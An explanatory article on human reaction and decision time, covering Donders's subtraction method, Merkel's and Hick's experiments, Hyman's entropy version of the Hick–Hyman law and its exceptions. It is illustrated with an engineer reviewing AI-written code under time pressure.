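# Human decision speed under choice complexity and time pressure

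## What decision speed means and how it is measured

Human decision speed is the time a person takes to respond once a situation calls for it. Physiologists began to measure it around 1850, and research since then has found that people generally respond more slowly when more things could happen and make more mistakes when they respond faster. Interface designers have relied on these findings, sometimes where they do not hold. The subject now also includes people who supervise artificial intelligence (AI), since an AI system can produce code, text and recommendations faster than anyone can read them, and somebody usually has to approve the result.

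Suppose a software engineer has 60 seconds to approve a change that an AI tool has made to a program that issues refunds, and she would like ten minutes. The numbers are only an illustration, but reviewers do face this kind of time pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many changes, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment.

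### Four things people call deciding

What the engineer does with her minute depends on what sort of decision she faces, and the word covers at least four.

She may be responding to a known signal. For example, an automatic test shows a red mark, and the team's rule is that red means reject. She knows in advance what could appear and what to do in each case, so she only has to notice which signal came and make the matching response. Psychologists call the time this takes choice reaction time. *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that it seldom exceeds one second, however many signals are possible. A 60-second limit therefore puts no time pressure on her.

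The engineer may instead be judging uncertain evidence. With no red mark to look for, she reads the code to find out whether it could ever pay the same refund twice. Each line makes one answer a little more probable, but no single line settles the question. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes a pure form of this task from 1958. Participants turned over cards bearing the letter P or Q to judge, for instance, whether the source held two Ps for every Q or equal numbers of each. They could look at as many cards as they needed. Each extra card took more time but made the answer more likely to be correct, and the models of evidence accumulation that psychologists now use start from the same idea. With one minute instead of ten, the engineer gathers less evidence.

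A decision can also involve weighing options. The AI tool has offered three versions of the change, and the engineer might judge each on speed, length, ease of testing and fit with the rest of the program. That makes twelve judgments, or five seconds each in a minute. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, distinguish rules that examine every option thoroughly from simpler ones, such as taking the option that is best on the most important attribute. If the engineer cares most about ease of testing and judges the versions only on that, she has three judgments to make and twenty seconds for each.

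Or she recognises the situation. She has dozens of times seen a program retry a payment without checking whether the earlier attempt went through, so she chooses the usual fix without comparing it with others. Researchers call it a recognition-primed decision when an experienced person takes the action that usually fits a typical case. Maule and Summers cite laboratory work in which people relied more on habits from earlier learning when time was short. A minute is plenty if the case is typical. If it only looks typical, she would have found that out in the other nine minutes.

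A real review can mix all four, and a single figure for how long the engineer took to decide does not separate them.

### Time as a measure of thought

Researchers cannot observe a decision directly, so they measure its duration indirectly. Before 1850, Johannes Müller, the leading physiologist of the day, predicted that science would probably never be able to measure even the speed of a nerve signal. Hermann von Helmholtz then did so in a frog. He stimulated the nerve to a muscle at one point close to the muscle and another further away, and recorded how much later the muscle contracted when he stimulated the further point. He divided the extra distance by the extra time and got a speed of no more than 100 feet per second. Subtracting one time from the other removed any delays common to both trials.

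He tried something similar with people, stimulating the skin at two places, one nearer the brain, and having the person react with the hand. The difference in reaction times gave a nerve speed of about 200 feet (60 metres) per second. But this reaction involved the brain, which might take longer to process a sensation from one place than from another. A colleague, Baxt, later removed the mental step by stimulating the nerve to the thumb muscles at the wrist and above the elbow, with the forearm fixed in plaster, and the figure fell to 33 metres per second. An experimenter who uses the method of subtraction attributes the whole difference between two conditions to the one factor being studied, even if other factors contribute.

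In 1868 the Utrecht physiologist Donders set out to measure how long mental processes take in *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* ("The speed of mental processes"). He listed twelve stages between a stimulus and a response, from the excitation of the sense organ to the moment the muscle overcomes the resistance of whatever it moves. He could not time each stage separately, so he added a mental act to the task and measured how much longer the whole response took. His clearest results come from three series of trials that he ran on himself in one evening. He heard a vowel and had to repeat it as fast as possible.

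| Task | What Donders had to do | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction | Repeat a vowel he knew was coming | 201 ms |
| Go/no-go reaction | Repeat one particular vowel, stay silent for the others | 237 ms |
| Choice reaction | Repeat whichever vowel came | 284 ms |

The go/no-go task adds the need to tell vowels apart, and the choice task also adds the need to select a response. By subtraction, telling the vowels apart took 36 ms and selecting the response took 47 ms. Donders also looked at his fastest trials, reasoning that a stray thought can lengthen a reaction but hardly shorten it. The two sets of figures averaged roughly 39 ms for telling the vowels apart and 36 ms for selecting the response.

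These times come from one man making one kind of response, and Donders's other experiments show that the time a choice adds depends on the task. Choosing between two signals added 56 ms when Donders repeated whichever of two vowels he heard. It added an average of 154 ms across five people when they answered a red light with the right hand and a white light with the left. He attributed the difference to habit, since everyone has practised imitating sounds but not responding to lights by this rule.

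Subtraction also assumes that adding a step leaves the other stages unchanged. Cattell's *The Time Taken Up by Cerebral Operations* (1886) gives a reason to doubt this. Cattell thought that a practised person prepares the response in advance, so the signal only releases it. When he gave the usual warning but showed the light only half the time, reactions slowed, even though the response was the same. Someone who does not know which vowel is coming also cannot prepare a single answer. The choice task therefore probably removes some preparation as well as adding a choice, and the 83 ms difference between Donders's simple and choice reactions includes both effects. Later experiments confirmed that an added requirement can alter the rest of the process.

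Reaction time runs from the appearance of a signal to the start of the response, and a good part of it is not spent deciding. Cattell's two practised observers took about 150 ms to react to a light. He estimated that the retina took 15 to 20 ms of this, the nerves about 50 ms and the muscle perhaps 5 to 10 ms, which left about half for the brain. Answering by voice instead of by hand added about 30 ms. His electric clock could be wrong by more than a tenth of a second when the current was too strong or too weak, so he checked it every day.

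Fixed delays of this size take up half of a 150 ms reaction but are negligible in a ten-minute review, which poses a different measurement problem. Liu and colleagues divide the duration of a task into the wait before the response starts and the time spent responding. Laboratory tasks limit the response to a key press. Outside the laboratory, responding often takes longer than the wait before it, in which case timing the whole task mostly measures the response.

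Most of the time measurements that software companies collect don't capture how long people spend thinking. A study by He and colleagues uses two intervals, one from the first saved work on a change to its acceptance or closure, and one from the first human review to the same end point. Both can include time when the change sits untouched, such as overnight. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the median time before projects merged a change written by an AI agent rose from roughly 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours by early 2026. This increase doesn't show that reviewers read more carefully, because the time to merge can also include waiting. Meta (2022) separates "Time In Review", which measures elapsed time, from "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a change, and monitors the latter to guard against rubber-stamping. Eyeball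 Time is closer to review time in the strict sense, which is the time a person spends on one AI output before accepting, changing or rejecting it, although reviewers can look at a screen without reading much.

### Bits and entropy

To relate decision time to the number of things that could happen, researchers needed a unit for the second quantity. They took it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A bit is the information a person gains on learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds. With eight equally likely signals, one such answer cuts the field to four, another to two, and another to one, so eight signals carry 3 bits. In general, n equally likely possibilities carry

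H = log₂ n

bits. H is the entropy, the average information needed to settle which possibility holds.

Possibilities are seldom equally likely, and a common event tells a person less than a rare one. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits when it happens. Weighting each event by how often it happens gives the general formula:

H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

If one of the eight signals turns up half the time and the other seven share the rest equally, the entropy drops from 3 bits to 2.4. There are still eight signals, but an observer who expects the common one is surprised less often.

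The same calculation applies to advice. Suppose an automatic checker labels each change sound or faulty and is right 9 times in 10, whichever label it gives. After the engineer sees the label, it could be right (probability 0.9, 0.15 bits) or wrong (probability 0.1, 3.32 bits), so her average remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits. If sound and faulty changes were equally common and she had no idea beforehand which this was, she started with 1 bit of uncertainty, and the checker removed only a little over half of it.

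Entropy doesn't account for consequences, so uncertainty about a spelling mistake and uncertainty about double refunds can both measure 0.47 bits. Calculating it also requires a complete list of possibilities with a probability for each. The psychologist Ray Hyman could plot reaction time against entropy in 1953 because he had such a list for his lamps, which lit up one at a time, but nobody has one for the ways a piece of refund code might go wrong.

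### Time pressure and its neighbours

Time pressure means having less time than one would take if free to choose. *Combining time and intensity effects in assessing operator information-processing load* (1997) expresses it as the ratio of the time a person needs to process the information to the time available, and tests this ratio on a simulation of air traffic control. An engineer who wants ten minutes and has one has a ratio of 10. *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, by Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, compares the ratio with two other models of how pressed people feel, one using the difference between the two times and the other a relative difference. An engineer who wants an hour and gets 51 minutes is also nine minutes short, but her ratio is under 1.2, and few people would call the two situations equal.

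A stated deadline is neither necessary nor sufficient for time pressure. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* set limits of 3, 6 and 9 minutes on people searching the literature for answers to clinical questions. Earlier work had found that such questions took 6.1 minutes on average, with wide variation, so the study predicted that the 3-minute limit would be too short for 84% of questions, the 6-minute limit for half, and the 9-minute limit for 16%. People's beliefs about the time allowed also matter. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, which used a standard laboratory card game, people who were told that the time allowed was usually too short did significantly worse than people who were told that it was usually enough.

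A machine or a queue sets the pace of work. *Conceptual qualitative system dynamics model for simulation of perceived workload*, a model of industrial work, separates the time a worker needs to finish a task from the interval between one task and the next. If an engineer receives a change every minute and each needs ten minutes to review, 60 arrive in an hour and she can review six properly. No single change has a deadline, so the pressure comes from the backlog, and she has some choice over which reviews it affects.

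Workload can be high without time pressure. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the burden on a person of reaching a given level of performance. Their questionnaire has separate ratings for mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (pressure from the rate or pace of the work), effort, frustration and the person's view of their own performance. In their validation study, mental demand was the main source of workload in thinking tasks without a time limit, while mental and temporal demand mattered equally in tasks with one. These results fit poorly with the 1997 model, in which the ratio of times determines both felt load and performance. The ratio may well suit air traffic control, where information has to be dealt with before the aircraft move on, but it does little to explain why a hard logic problem is tiring when there is no time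 limit.

High stakes are also distinct from time pressure. Maule and Summers list a decision's importance, and whether the decider will have to answer for it, as separate influences on how people choose. Stakes and time pressure can still interact. If the refund program handles millions, the engineer may want thirty minutes instead of ten, which raises her ratio from 10 to 30 even though the time available hasn't changed.

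Laboratory studies usually create time pressure by setting a deadline for each item. Heitz describes an experiment in which participants had to name the middle letter of a row such as HHSHH within time limits ranging from 200 to 700 ms. Deadlines also add some workload. In *Research on the Applicability of Touchscreens in Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Missions*, time pressure affected all six workload ratings, temporal demand by far the most, whereas making the task harder mainly affected mental demand. Laboratory research rarely involves high stakes. Maule and Summers note that most of it has students make hypothetical choices between apartments or gambles.

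Experiments also usually lack a queue of items that share one time limit. A participant who gets 60 seconds for every item cannot save time on an easy one to use on a hard one. The engineer, with eight changes to review in eight minutes, can pass seven trivial ones in ten seconds each and keep nearly seven minutes for the refund code, provided she can tell at a glance which seven are trivial.

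## The Hick–Hyman law

Under the Hick–Hyman law, choice reaction time rises linearly with the entropy of the signals. If all the signals are equally likely, each doubling of their number adds roughly the same amount of time. The law is named after the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman, who published their experiments in 1952 and 1953. Hick started from much older measurements.

### Merkel's ten fingers

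Donders had compared one possible signal with two. Merkel, in *Die zeitlichen Verhältnisse der Willensthätigkeit* ("The timing of voluntary action", 1885), tested up to ten. He began the work in 1882 in the laboratory of Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology. The observer looked through a small tube into a dark box, with his fingers on a row of keys. When a light came on and showed a numeral, he let go of the matching key, which stopped a clock. The numerals 1 to 5 stood for the fingers of the right hand and I to V for those of the left. For two possible signals Merkel used only 1 and 2, and he then added one numeral and its finger at a time.

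To separate recognising a numeral from choosing a finger, Merkel ran some trials in which the observer waited until he had recognised the numeral but always lifted the same finger. This took only 21 to 25 ms longer than a simple reaction, however many numerals were possible. Merkel attributed this to people's familiarity with numerals. Reaction time increased with the number of possible numerals only in the trials where the right finger depended on the numeral.

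Nine of Merkel's ten observers averaged 187 ms with one possible signal, 316 ms with two, 434 ms with four and 622 ms with ten. The tenth, G. L., often lifted the wrong finger and was much faster. Choosing between two fingers took him 24.5 ms, against 82 to 155 ms for the others. Merkel noted that people who confuse the signals also respond faster when they are correct.

The curve that Hick later worked from shows averages for Merkel's nine observers, and it describes the group better than it describes any one of them. With four signals, the quickest observer spent 177 ms on the choice and the slowest 300 ms, while with ten signals all nine spent between 395 and 448 ms. Some slowed down only a little when Merkel added a third signal and a lot when he added a fourth, and others did the reverse. After about 300 more practice trials, one observer's choice time with ten signals fell from 417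 to 82 ms.

### Hick's logarithm

Liu and colleagues credit an earlier psychologist, Blank, with first proposing that reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of signals, though Blank did not explain why. Hick offered an explanation in *On the Rate of Gain of Information* (1952). He treated the person as a communication channel with a maximum rate of taking in information. On this view, a signal that carries twice as much information takes twice as long to process, and the information in a choice among equally likely signals is the logarithm of their number.

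Hick's formula for n equally likely signals is

RT = K log(n + 1)

where RT is the average reaction time and K is a constant estimated from the data. He added the 1 because the person is also uncertain whether any signal has come yet, so "no signal" counts as one more possibility. Even a simple reaction then involves one bit, since log₂(1 + 1) = 1, and simple and choice reactions fall on one curve.

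The formula fits Merkel's data well. His observers took 187 ms with one signal, so K is 187 ms per bit, and the formula then predicts the times for larger numbers of signals without further adjustment.

| Possible signals | Merkel's nine observers | 187 × log₂(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 ms | 187 ms |
| 2 | 316 ms | 296 ms |
| 4 | 434 ms | 434 ms |
| 8 | 602 ms | 593 ms |
| 10 | 622 ms | 647 ms |

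The formula's predictions are never off by more than 25 ms. They do not capture the flattening at the end, where increasing the number of signals from eight to ten added only 20 ms.

Hick then collected his own data. Liu and colleagues describe the apparatus, which had ten lamps in an irregular circle and ten Morse keys, one for each finger. Every five seconds a lamp chosen at random lit up, and the subject pressed its key. For the first experiment Hick was the only subject. He practised for more than 8,000 trials, varied the number of lamps in use from two to ten, and left out the trials in which he pressed the wrong key. His fitted equation was

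RT = 0.518 log₁₀(n + 1) seconds,

which gives 247 ms for two lamps and 539 ms for ten. In bits, this is 156 ms per bit, or 6.4 bits per second. The constant for Merkel's observers works out at 5.3 bits per second, and Hick put the general rate at about five.

Researchers still test models of decision-making against Hick's response times. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) describes an AI model trained to tell apart handwritten digits, which answered once its remaining uncertainty fell below a set level. Its response time rose roughly logarithmically with the number of digits it had to choose among, as in Hick's experiments.

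How much weight the figure of five bits per second can bear is less clear. One difficulty is the 1 in the formula, which treats "no signal" as exactly as likely as each lamp. Hick found that n + 1 fitted his data better than n alone, but the advantage may come from another source. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* sets Hick's equation beside the version that more recent work uses:

RT = T₀ + a log(n)

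Here T₀ covers the fixed sensory and muscular delays that Cattell had tried to estimate. Hick's formula has no separate term for them, so they lower the rate it gives. Fitting the newer formula to Merkel's times for two and ten signals gives a slope of about 132 ms per bit, or 7.6 bits per second instead of 5.3 from the same measurements.

The psychologist Donald Laming objected to treating a person as a communication channel. According to *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*, he pointed out that Hick's subjects received signals one at a time. Shannon's theorem about channel capacity depends on coding messages cleverly, and a person who has to answer each lamp as it lights can't do that. If Laming is right, the logarithmic curve still holds, but "five bits per second" is only the reciprocal of its slope and doesn't measure a capacity.

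### Hurrying and making errors

Merkel's subject G. L. had shown that a person can be fast by being careless. Hick's theory had to allow for this, because someone who presses keys at random is very quick but takes in no information. In his second experiment, Hick and another well-trained subject deliberately responded fast enough to make errors, and Hick kept the errors in the analysis.

To work out how much information the subjects still extracted, Hick estimated how often each key followed each lamp. If x is the lamp and y the key, the information that gets through is

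I = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

I is the entropy of the lamps minus the uncertainty that remains about which lamp was lit once we know which key the subject pressed. If the subject never errs, no uncertainty remains and I equals the full entropy. Hick then converted I into what he called the degree of choice, nₑ, which replaces n in the formula. It is the number of equally likely lamps that would carry the same information if the subject made no mistakes.

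Suppose there are ten lamps and the errors fall evenly on the nine wrong keys. On Hick's own equation the trade would look like this:

| Errors | Information extracted | Degree of choice | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.32 bits | 10 | 539 ms |
| 5% | 2.88 bits | 7.3 | 477 ms |
| 10% | 2.54 bits | 5.8 | 431 ms |
| 20% | 1.97 bits | 3.9 | 358 ms |

A subject who responds to ten lamps and gets one in five wrong extracts about as much information as an error-free subject does from four lamps, and should take about as long. Hick found that log(nₑ + 1), where nₑ is this equivalent number of lamps, again fitted better than log(nₑ). He concluded that the information a person extracts is, on average, proportional to the time taken.

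Later work restricts this result. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Paul Fitts that, once errors leave more than 0.6 bits of uncertainty, further hurrying loses information faster than it saves time. In the ten-lamp example the limit comes at about 7% errors, so the times in the last two rows of the table are probably too short. Also, if hurrying were equivalent to having fewer signals, one line should fit both. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* describes experiments in which Pachella and Fisher put limits on people's speed. Time and information again followed a roughly straight line, but its coefficients changed with the number of alternatives, and it levelled off when people took a long time. Hick's conversion is therefore a fair approximation for careful subjects who make a few mistakes, but a poor one for subjects in a great hurry.

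### Hyman's three ways of changing uncertainty

In his main experiment, Hick changed uncertainty only by changing the number of lamps. More lamps also mean more keys, more fingers and more places to look, any of which could slow people down. Hyman, in *Stimulus Information as a Determinant of Reaction Time* (1953), separated uncertainty from the number of lamps. Four subjects each made about 15,000 reactions, saying aloud the name assigned to the lamp that lit up.

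Hyman varied the uncertainty in three experiments:

- **Number.** He used from one to eight equally likely lamps, which gives 0 to 3 bits.
- **Frequency.** He made some lamps light up more often than others. The number of lamps could then stay the same while the entropy fell.
- **Order.** He made the next lamp depend partly on the last one, so that a subject who knew the rules could often guess what was coming.

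Order needs a slightly longer formula than the others. One calculates the entropy of the next lamp separately for each lamp that could have come before it, and averages the results:

H = Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ|ᵢ log₂(1/pⱼ|ᵢ)

where pⱼ|ᵢ is the probability that lamp j follows lamp i. For example, suppose that four lamps are equally common overall, but after any given lamp one particular lamp comes next 7 times in 10 and each of the others once in 10. An observer who ignored the order would face 2 bits of uncertainty. One who has learned it faces 1.36.

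The subjects had to learn the frequencies and the order before they could respond to them, which is one reason the experiments needed so many reactions. Liu and colleagues point out that this is a problem because people who practise enough to learn the probabilities also get better at the task, and practice makes the line less steep.

The average times from the three experiments lay close to a single straight line for each subject. For the subject G. C. the line was

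RT = 212 + 153 H

in milliseconds, with H in bits. With two equally likely lamps H is 1 and the expected time is 212 + 153, or 365 ms. Four lamps carry 2 bits and take 212 + 306, or 518 ms, and eight lamps carry 3 bits and take 212 + 459, or 671 ms. Each doubling costs G. C. another 153 ms, so a single extra lamp matters less and less. Going from two lamps to three adds about 90 ms, and going from seven to eight adds about 30.

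The line also applies when the lamps are not equally likely. For the previous section's eight signals, one of which turns up half the time (an entropy of 2.4 bits), G. C. should take about 580 ms on average, some 90 ms less than with eight equally likely lamps. A theory in which only the number of lamps matters cannot account for this difference. Hick had plotted reaction time against the number of alternatives, and Hyman's results are the main reason for stating the law in terms of entropy instead.

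### Single signals do not follow the line

Hyman then looked inside his conditions, at the times for each lamp separately. If the time for a signal depended on how much information that signal carried, a signal with probability pᵢ would take

Tᵢ = a + b log₂(1/pᵢ)

and the average over all signals would be a + bH, which is the law. The reasoning doesn't work in reverse, though. The averages can lie on the line even if the single signals don't, as long as the departures cancel out.

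Hyman found that, within a condition, people answered rare signals faster than the line implies and common ones more slowly. A signal that comes up once in 16 times carries 4 bits and should take 824 ms on participant G. C.'s line, but the measured time was 585 ms.

The average reaction time in a condition can fit the Hick–Hyman law even when the times for individual signals differ from its predictions by almost a quarter of a second. Suppose one lamp lights up 13 times in 16 and each of three others once in 16. The entropy is 0.99 bits, for which G. C.'s line gives an average of 364 ms. Applied to each lamp separately, the line gives 258 ms for the common lamp and 824 ms for each rare one. If the rare lamps actually take 585 ms and the common lamp 313 ms, the average is still 364 ms, because the common lamp comes up often enough for its extra 55 ms to offset the 239 ms saved on each rare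 lamp.

Immediate repeats were a second exception. When the same lamp lit up twice in a row, people responded unusually fast the second time, even if a repeat was no more likely than any other lamp and so carried the same information. Much of this advantage disappears if half a second passes before the next signal, which suggests that some of it is a brief after-effect of the last response and has little to do with expectation.

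Conditions in which Hyman did not allow repeats were a more direct test. With four lamps and no repeats, only three lamps can come next, so the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.58 and G. C.'s expected time falls from 518 to 455 ms. But barring repeats slowed people down, probably because removing the fastest reactions from the average had a larger effect than making the next lamp easier to guess. Reaction time seems to depend on which lamp the observer can rule out, but entropy does not depend on this.

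### The law stated exactly

In its general form the law is

RT = a + bH

RT is a person's average choice reaction time over many trials. H is the entropy of the signals, or the information transmitted if the person makes errors. The constant a is what the reaction time would be if the person knew which signal was coming, and b is the extra time per bit. Both vary between people and tasks, and b is smaller when people have practised more or when the signals naturally match their responses.

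Hyman proposed the straight line for 0 to 3 bits, or up to eight equally likely signals. Liu and colleagues reviewed the later experiments and concluded that it holds consistently only for simple tasks, from 1 bit to 3 or 4 bits. With larger sets, people are usually faster than the line predicts. G. C.'s line reaches one second, the usual ceiling for choice reactions, at about 36 equally likely signals. The limit depends on the task, however. One experiment in which people named words found a straight line up to about 10 bits.

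In Hick's and Hyman's experiments each lamp had its own response, so uncertainty about the signal and uncertainty about the response always rose together. But if eight lamps share two keys, the signal carries 3 bits and the response only 1, and the formula does not specify which to use for H. Wifall, Hazeltine and Mordkoff separated the two kinds of uncertainty in *The roles of stimulus and response uncertainty in forced-choice performance* (2016) and proposed a revised form of the law as a result.

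People still apply the law well outside these limits. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) compares the cost of automating part of a task with the cost of automating all of it. It assumes that the human labour needed to classify something is proportional to the reduction in entropy. As evidence, it cites Hick and Hyman, along with studies which found that people read unexpected words more slowly and take longer to make yes-or-no decisions when they are less certain.

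These studies support a link between uncertainty and time, but the two are not proportional, even in Hyman's lamp data, because of the constant a. Going from 1 bit to 2 doubles the information but raises G. C.'s time only from 365 to 518 ms, an increase of 42%. Longer tasks depart further from proportionality. An engineer deciding whether a piece of refund code is sound or faulty resolves at most 1 bit, the same as a subject who tells one lamp from another in about a third of a second, but she would like ten minutes. Nearly all of that time goes on finding the evidence, which the subject has as soon as the lamp lights up.

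## When the Hick–Hyman law fails or does not apply

Even in tasks that closely resemble Hick's, in which every signal is plain and has its own response, the law sometimes fails.

### Signals that lead straight to the response

In an experiment J. Alfred Leonard published in 1959, people rested their fingers on vibrators and pressed whichever one vibrated. Choosing among eight took no longer than choosing between two. For Hyman's subject G. C., who named lamps, the fitted line gives a difference of 306 ms between two and eight choices.

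G. H. Mowbray reported a similar result in 1960 for people who read numerals aloud. Merkel's observers also responded to numerals, but by lifting a finger, and their reaction times nearly doubled as the number of possible numerals rose from two to eight. Both groups knew their numerals well, but a numeral is linked more directly to its spoken name than to a finger. Psychologists say the two tasks differ in stimulus–response compatibility, which is how naturally a response follows from its signal.

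In *Predicting Human Performance IV*, Teichner and Krebs (1972) pooled data from 59 studies of choice reaction time to visual signals. Among people with little practice, reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of signals when they pressed a key for a light or a numeral, or named the position of a light, but it stayed level when they read a numeral aloud. Pressing a key for a light was quickest with up to about four signals, and reading numerals aloud was quickest with more.

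Teichner and Krebs attribute the differences to the translation each task requires. When a light and its key share a position, the person only has to press where the light is. Pressing a key for a numeral requires turning a number into a position, and naming a light's position requires turning a position into a word. Hick's task probably required some translation too, because his lamps were arranged in an irregular circle and his keys were not.

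The effect of the number of choices on reaction time depends on how compatible the signals and responses are. Dassonville (1999) describes one account, in which people search the possible responses for the right one, and this takes longer when there are more of them. When signal and response are highly compatible, the number of choices has little or no effect, presumably because no search is needed.

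In 1965, Morin and Forrin had first-grade and third-grade children name numerals to test whether compatibility is just practice acquired before the experiment. If it were, extra numerals should have slowed the older children less, because they had presumably named many more numerals. Extra numerals slowed neither group much. The results varied a great deal between children, so the experiment doesn't rule out a role for practice, but it suggests that years at school are a poor measure of it.

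Even in these tasks, people are faster when they know exactly which response is coming. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection of verbal name codes*, confirmed that the time to name a digit is the same whether there are two possible digits or as many as eight, but found that it is shorter when there is only one. Leonard's vibrator task showed the same pattern. Frith and Done (1986), in *Routes to action in reaction time tasks*, examined whether people with a single vibrator were faster because they anticipated the vibration. Making its timing easier to predict sped up single-vibrator and several-vibrator trials equally, so anticipation did not explain the gap. They proposed that touch has a direct route to the response, and that a still faster route is available only when one response is possible.

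Leonard's result also depends on a strong signal. Kveraga and Hughes (2005), in *Effects of stimulus-response uncertainty on saccades to near-threshold targets*, cite work by Ten Hoopen and colleagues in which the number of possible fingers had a robust effect when the vibrations were weak and slow.

### Practice

Practice can weaken or remove the effect of the number of choices, much as a natural link between signal and response does. Mowbray and Rhoades reported in 1959 that about six months of practice at pressing keys removed the extra time needed to respond to a larger set of signals. Accounts differ on the size of that set. Liu and colleagues say the experiment compared two possibilities with up to ten, while Teichner and Krebs describe a comparison of two and four over 45,000 trials. In other experiments, practice only reduced the extra time. Knight and Dagnall, for example, saw it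 fall from 73 to 23 ms per bit over two months.

Teichner and Krebs fitted lines to the results of several laboratories to show how practice changes the times for people who press a key for a numeral. Their equations give these values:

| Practice trials | 2 numerals | 4 numerals | 8 numerals | Average cost per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 527 ms | 807 ms | 1,106 ms | 290 ms |
| 1,000 | 428 ms | 638 ms | 889 ms | 230 ms |
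| 10,000 | 329 ms | 469 ms | 672 ms | 170 ms |

Practice shortens reaction time most when there are many choices, so the line relating reaction time to information becomes flatter as well as lower. With lights instead of numerals, the time per bit starts lower and falls less, from roughly 160 to 125 ms over the same range of practice. This fits the idea that practice mainly speeds up the translation of stimulus into response, since lights need little translation. The figures combine different people in different laboratories, and nobody followed one group from 100 trials to 10,000.

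To check their equations for lights and keys, Teichner and Krebs set the amount of practice to 8,000 trials, as many as Hick had given himself. The predicted times came within 30 ms of Hick's, although they had not used his data. They called this "probably incredibly good luck", since Hick's times came from one man. If the match is sound, the information rate Hick measured applies to a particular amount of practice, and people with less or more practice would have different rates.

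It is uncertain how much practice it takes to flatten the line completely. Teichner and Krebs extended their lines to an assumed minimum of 200 ms and estimated that people pressing keys for numerals would need more than a million trials. The 200 ms was an arbitrary choice, and a different minimum would give a different estimate.

The psychologist A. T. Welford raised a different doubt about these experiments. In 1,000 trials, a person responds to each lamp about 500 times if there are two lamps, but only 125 times if there are eight. Part of the slowing seen with more lamps may therefore come from having less practice with each one. If so, the slowing would shrink over a long experiment as the less practiced responses catch up. Teichner and Krebs thought the question was still open.

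Robert Seibel published the most extreme result in 1963. On each trial, some of ten lights came on, and the subject pressed all the matching buttons at once. At least one light was always lit, so there were 1,023 possible patterns, or 10 bits. After more than 75,000 trials, people responded to these almost as fast as to a set of 31 patterns, or 5 bits. On G. C.'s line, responses to the larger set should take about 770 ms longer.

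The result is less surprising than it sounds because the 1,023 patterns are combinations of only ten lights, each with its own button, so a subject who handles each finger separately has ten pairings to learn. Seibel's times were also so short overall that Teichner and Krebs suspected a constant error in his measurements and added 220 ms to the times before using them. Such an error would affect both sets equally, so it would not change the difference between them.

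### Eye movements

People need no laboratory practice to look at something that has just appeared. In *Saccades operate in violation of Hick's law*, Kveraga, Boucher and Hughes (2002) had people respond to visual targets by moving their eyes to the target, moving their eyes away from it, or pressing a key assigned to its position. The number of possible positions had no effect on how soon people began to look at a target, but it slowed the other two responses, in line with the law.

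Looking towards and looking away both involve moving the eyes, and the targets are the same, so the difference must lie in the link between target and response. Kveraga and colleagues attribute it to nerve pathways laid out like a map of the visual field, which turn activity at one place on the map directly into a command to look there. This direct route isn't available for looking away.

In *Smooth pursuit under stimulus-response uncertainty does not follow Hick's law* (Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues, 2004), the eyes began to follow a moving target equally soon however many targets were possible. When people tracked with a joystick, they were slower with two possibilities than with one, but adding more did not slow them significantly further. Berryhill, Kveraga and Hughes (2005) tested joystick pointing with one, two, four and eight targets in *Effects of directional uncertainty on visually-guided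 joystick pointing*. Reaction times showed nearly the same step from one target to two, then rose only slightly.

Wright, Marino and colleagues (2007) showed in *Visually guided, aimed movements can be unaffected by stimulus–response uncertainty* that aimed arm movements can also violate the law. A follow-up from the same group, *Exploring attention-based explanations for some violations of Hick's law for aimed movements*, points out that in both the eye and arm experiments, the signal was an abrupt change at the place where the person had to look or reach.

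In other arrangements, eye movements do slow down. *The oculomotor signature of expected surprise* cites evidence that they follow the law when a cue tells the viewer which of several targets to look at. To the researchers' surprise, its own experiment found that the law also fitted ordinary movements to a visible target, even though the viewer had only one response to make. Competition between targets also delays eye movements. In *Proximal procrastination of saccades*, people who could look at either of two rings started about 40 ms later than people who saw one. When targets were faint and could appear in four or eight positions, people often made a first movement that was in the right direction but too short, and then a second to correct it.

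*An anti-Hick's effect in monkey and human saccade reaction times* reports the reverse of Hick's result. Together, the eye-movement studies support a narrow exception to the law, where a single clear event happens at the place to look and extra possibilities add little or no reaction time.

In these eye movements, as with Leonard's vibrators, Mowbray's numerals and Seibel's lights, the stimulus is linked directly to its response, so people do not have to search through alternatives. The link is built into the body for a glance or a touch, people learn it at school for a numeral, and they can learn it over tens of thousands of trials for a row of lights. A new operator has no such link for a warning light that means "press the third button on the left panel."

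### Looking for things and comparing them

All these tasks present the signal to the person. On a menu, a shelf or a page of search results, people first have to find what they want, and the time this takes depends on how they search for it.

Suppose someone scans an unordered list of n items one at a time for an item that is certainly there and equally likely to be in any position. On average, the person looks at (n + 1)/2 items, so doubling the length of the list roughly doubles the search time. Under the Hick–Hyman law, doubling it would add only a fixed amount of time.

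In an alphabetical list, the person can do better by opening it in the middle, seeing which half holds the word, and repeatedly halving what is left in the same way. This takes log₂ n steps, the same expression as the entropy of n equally likely signals. The resemblance is mathematical, since any method that keeps dividing the remaining items gives a logarithm. Liu and colleagues cite two experiments that found logarithmic times, one by Landauer and Nachbar on nested menus and one by Cockburn and Gutwin on scrolling through alphabetical menus. Neither experiment measured choice reactions of the kind Hick studied.

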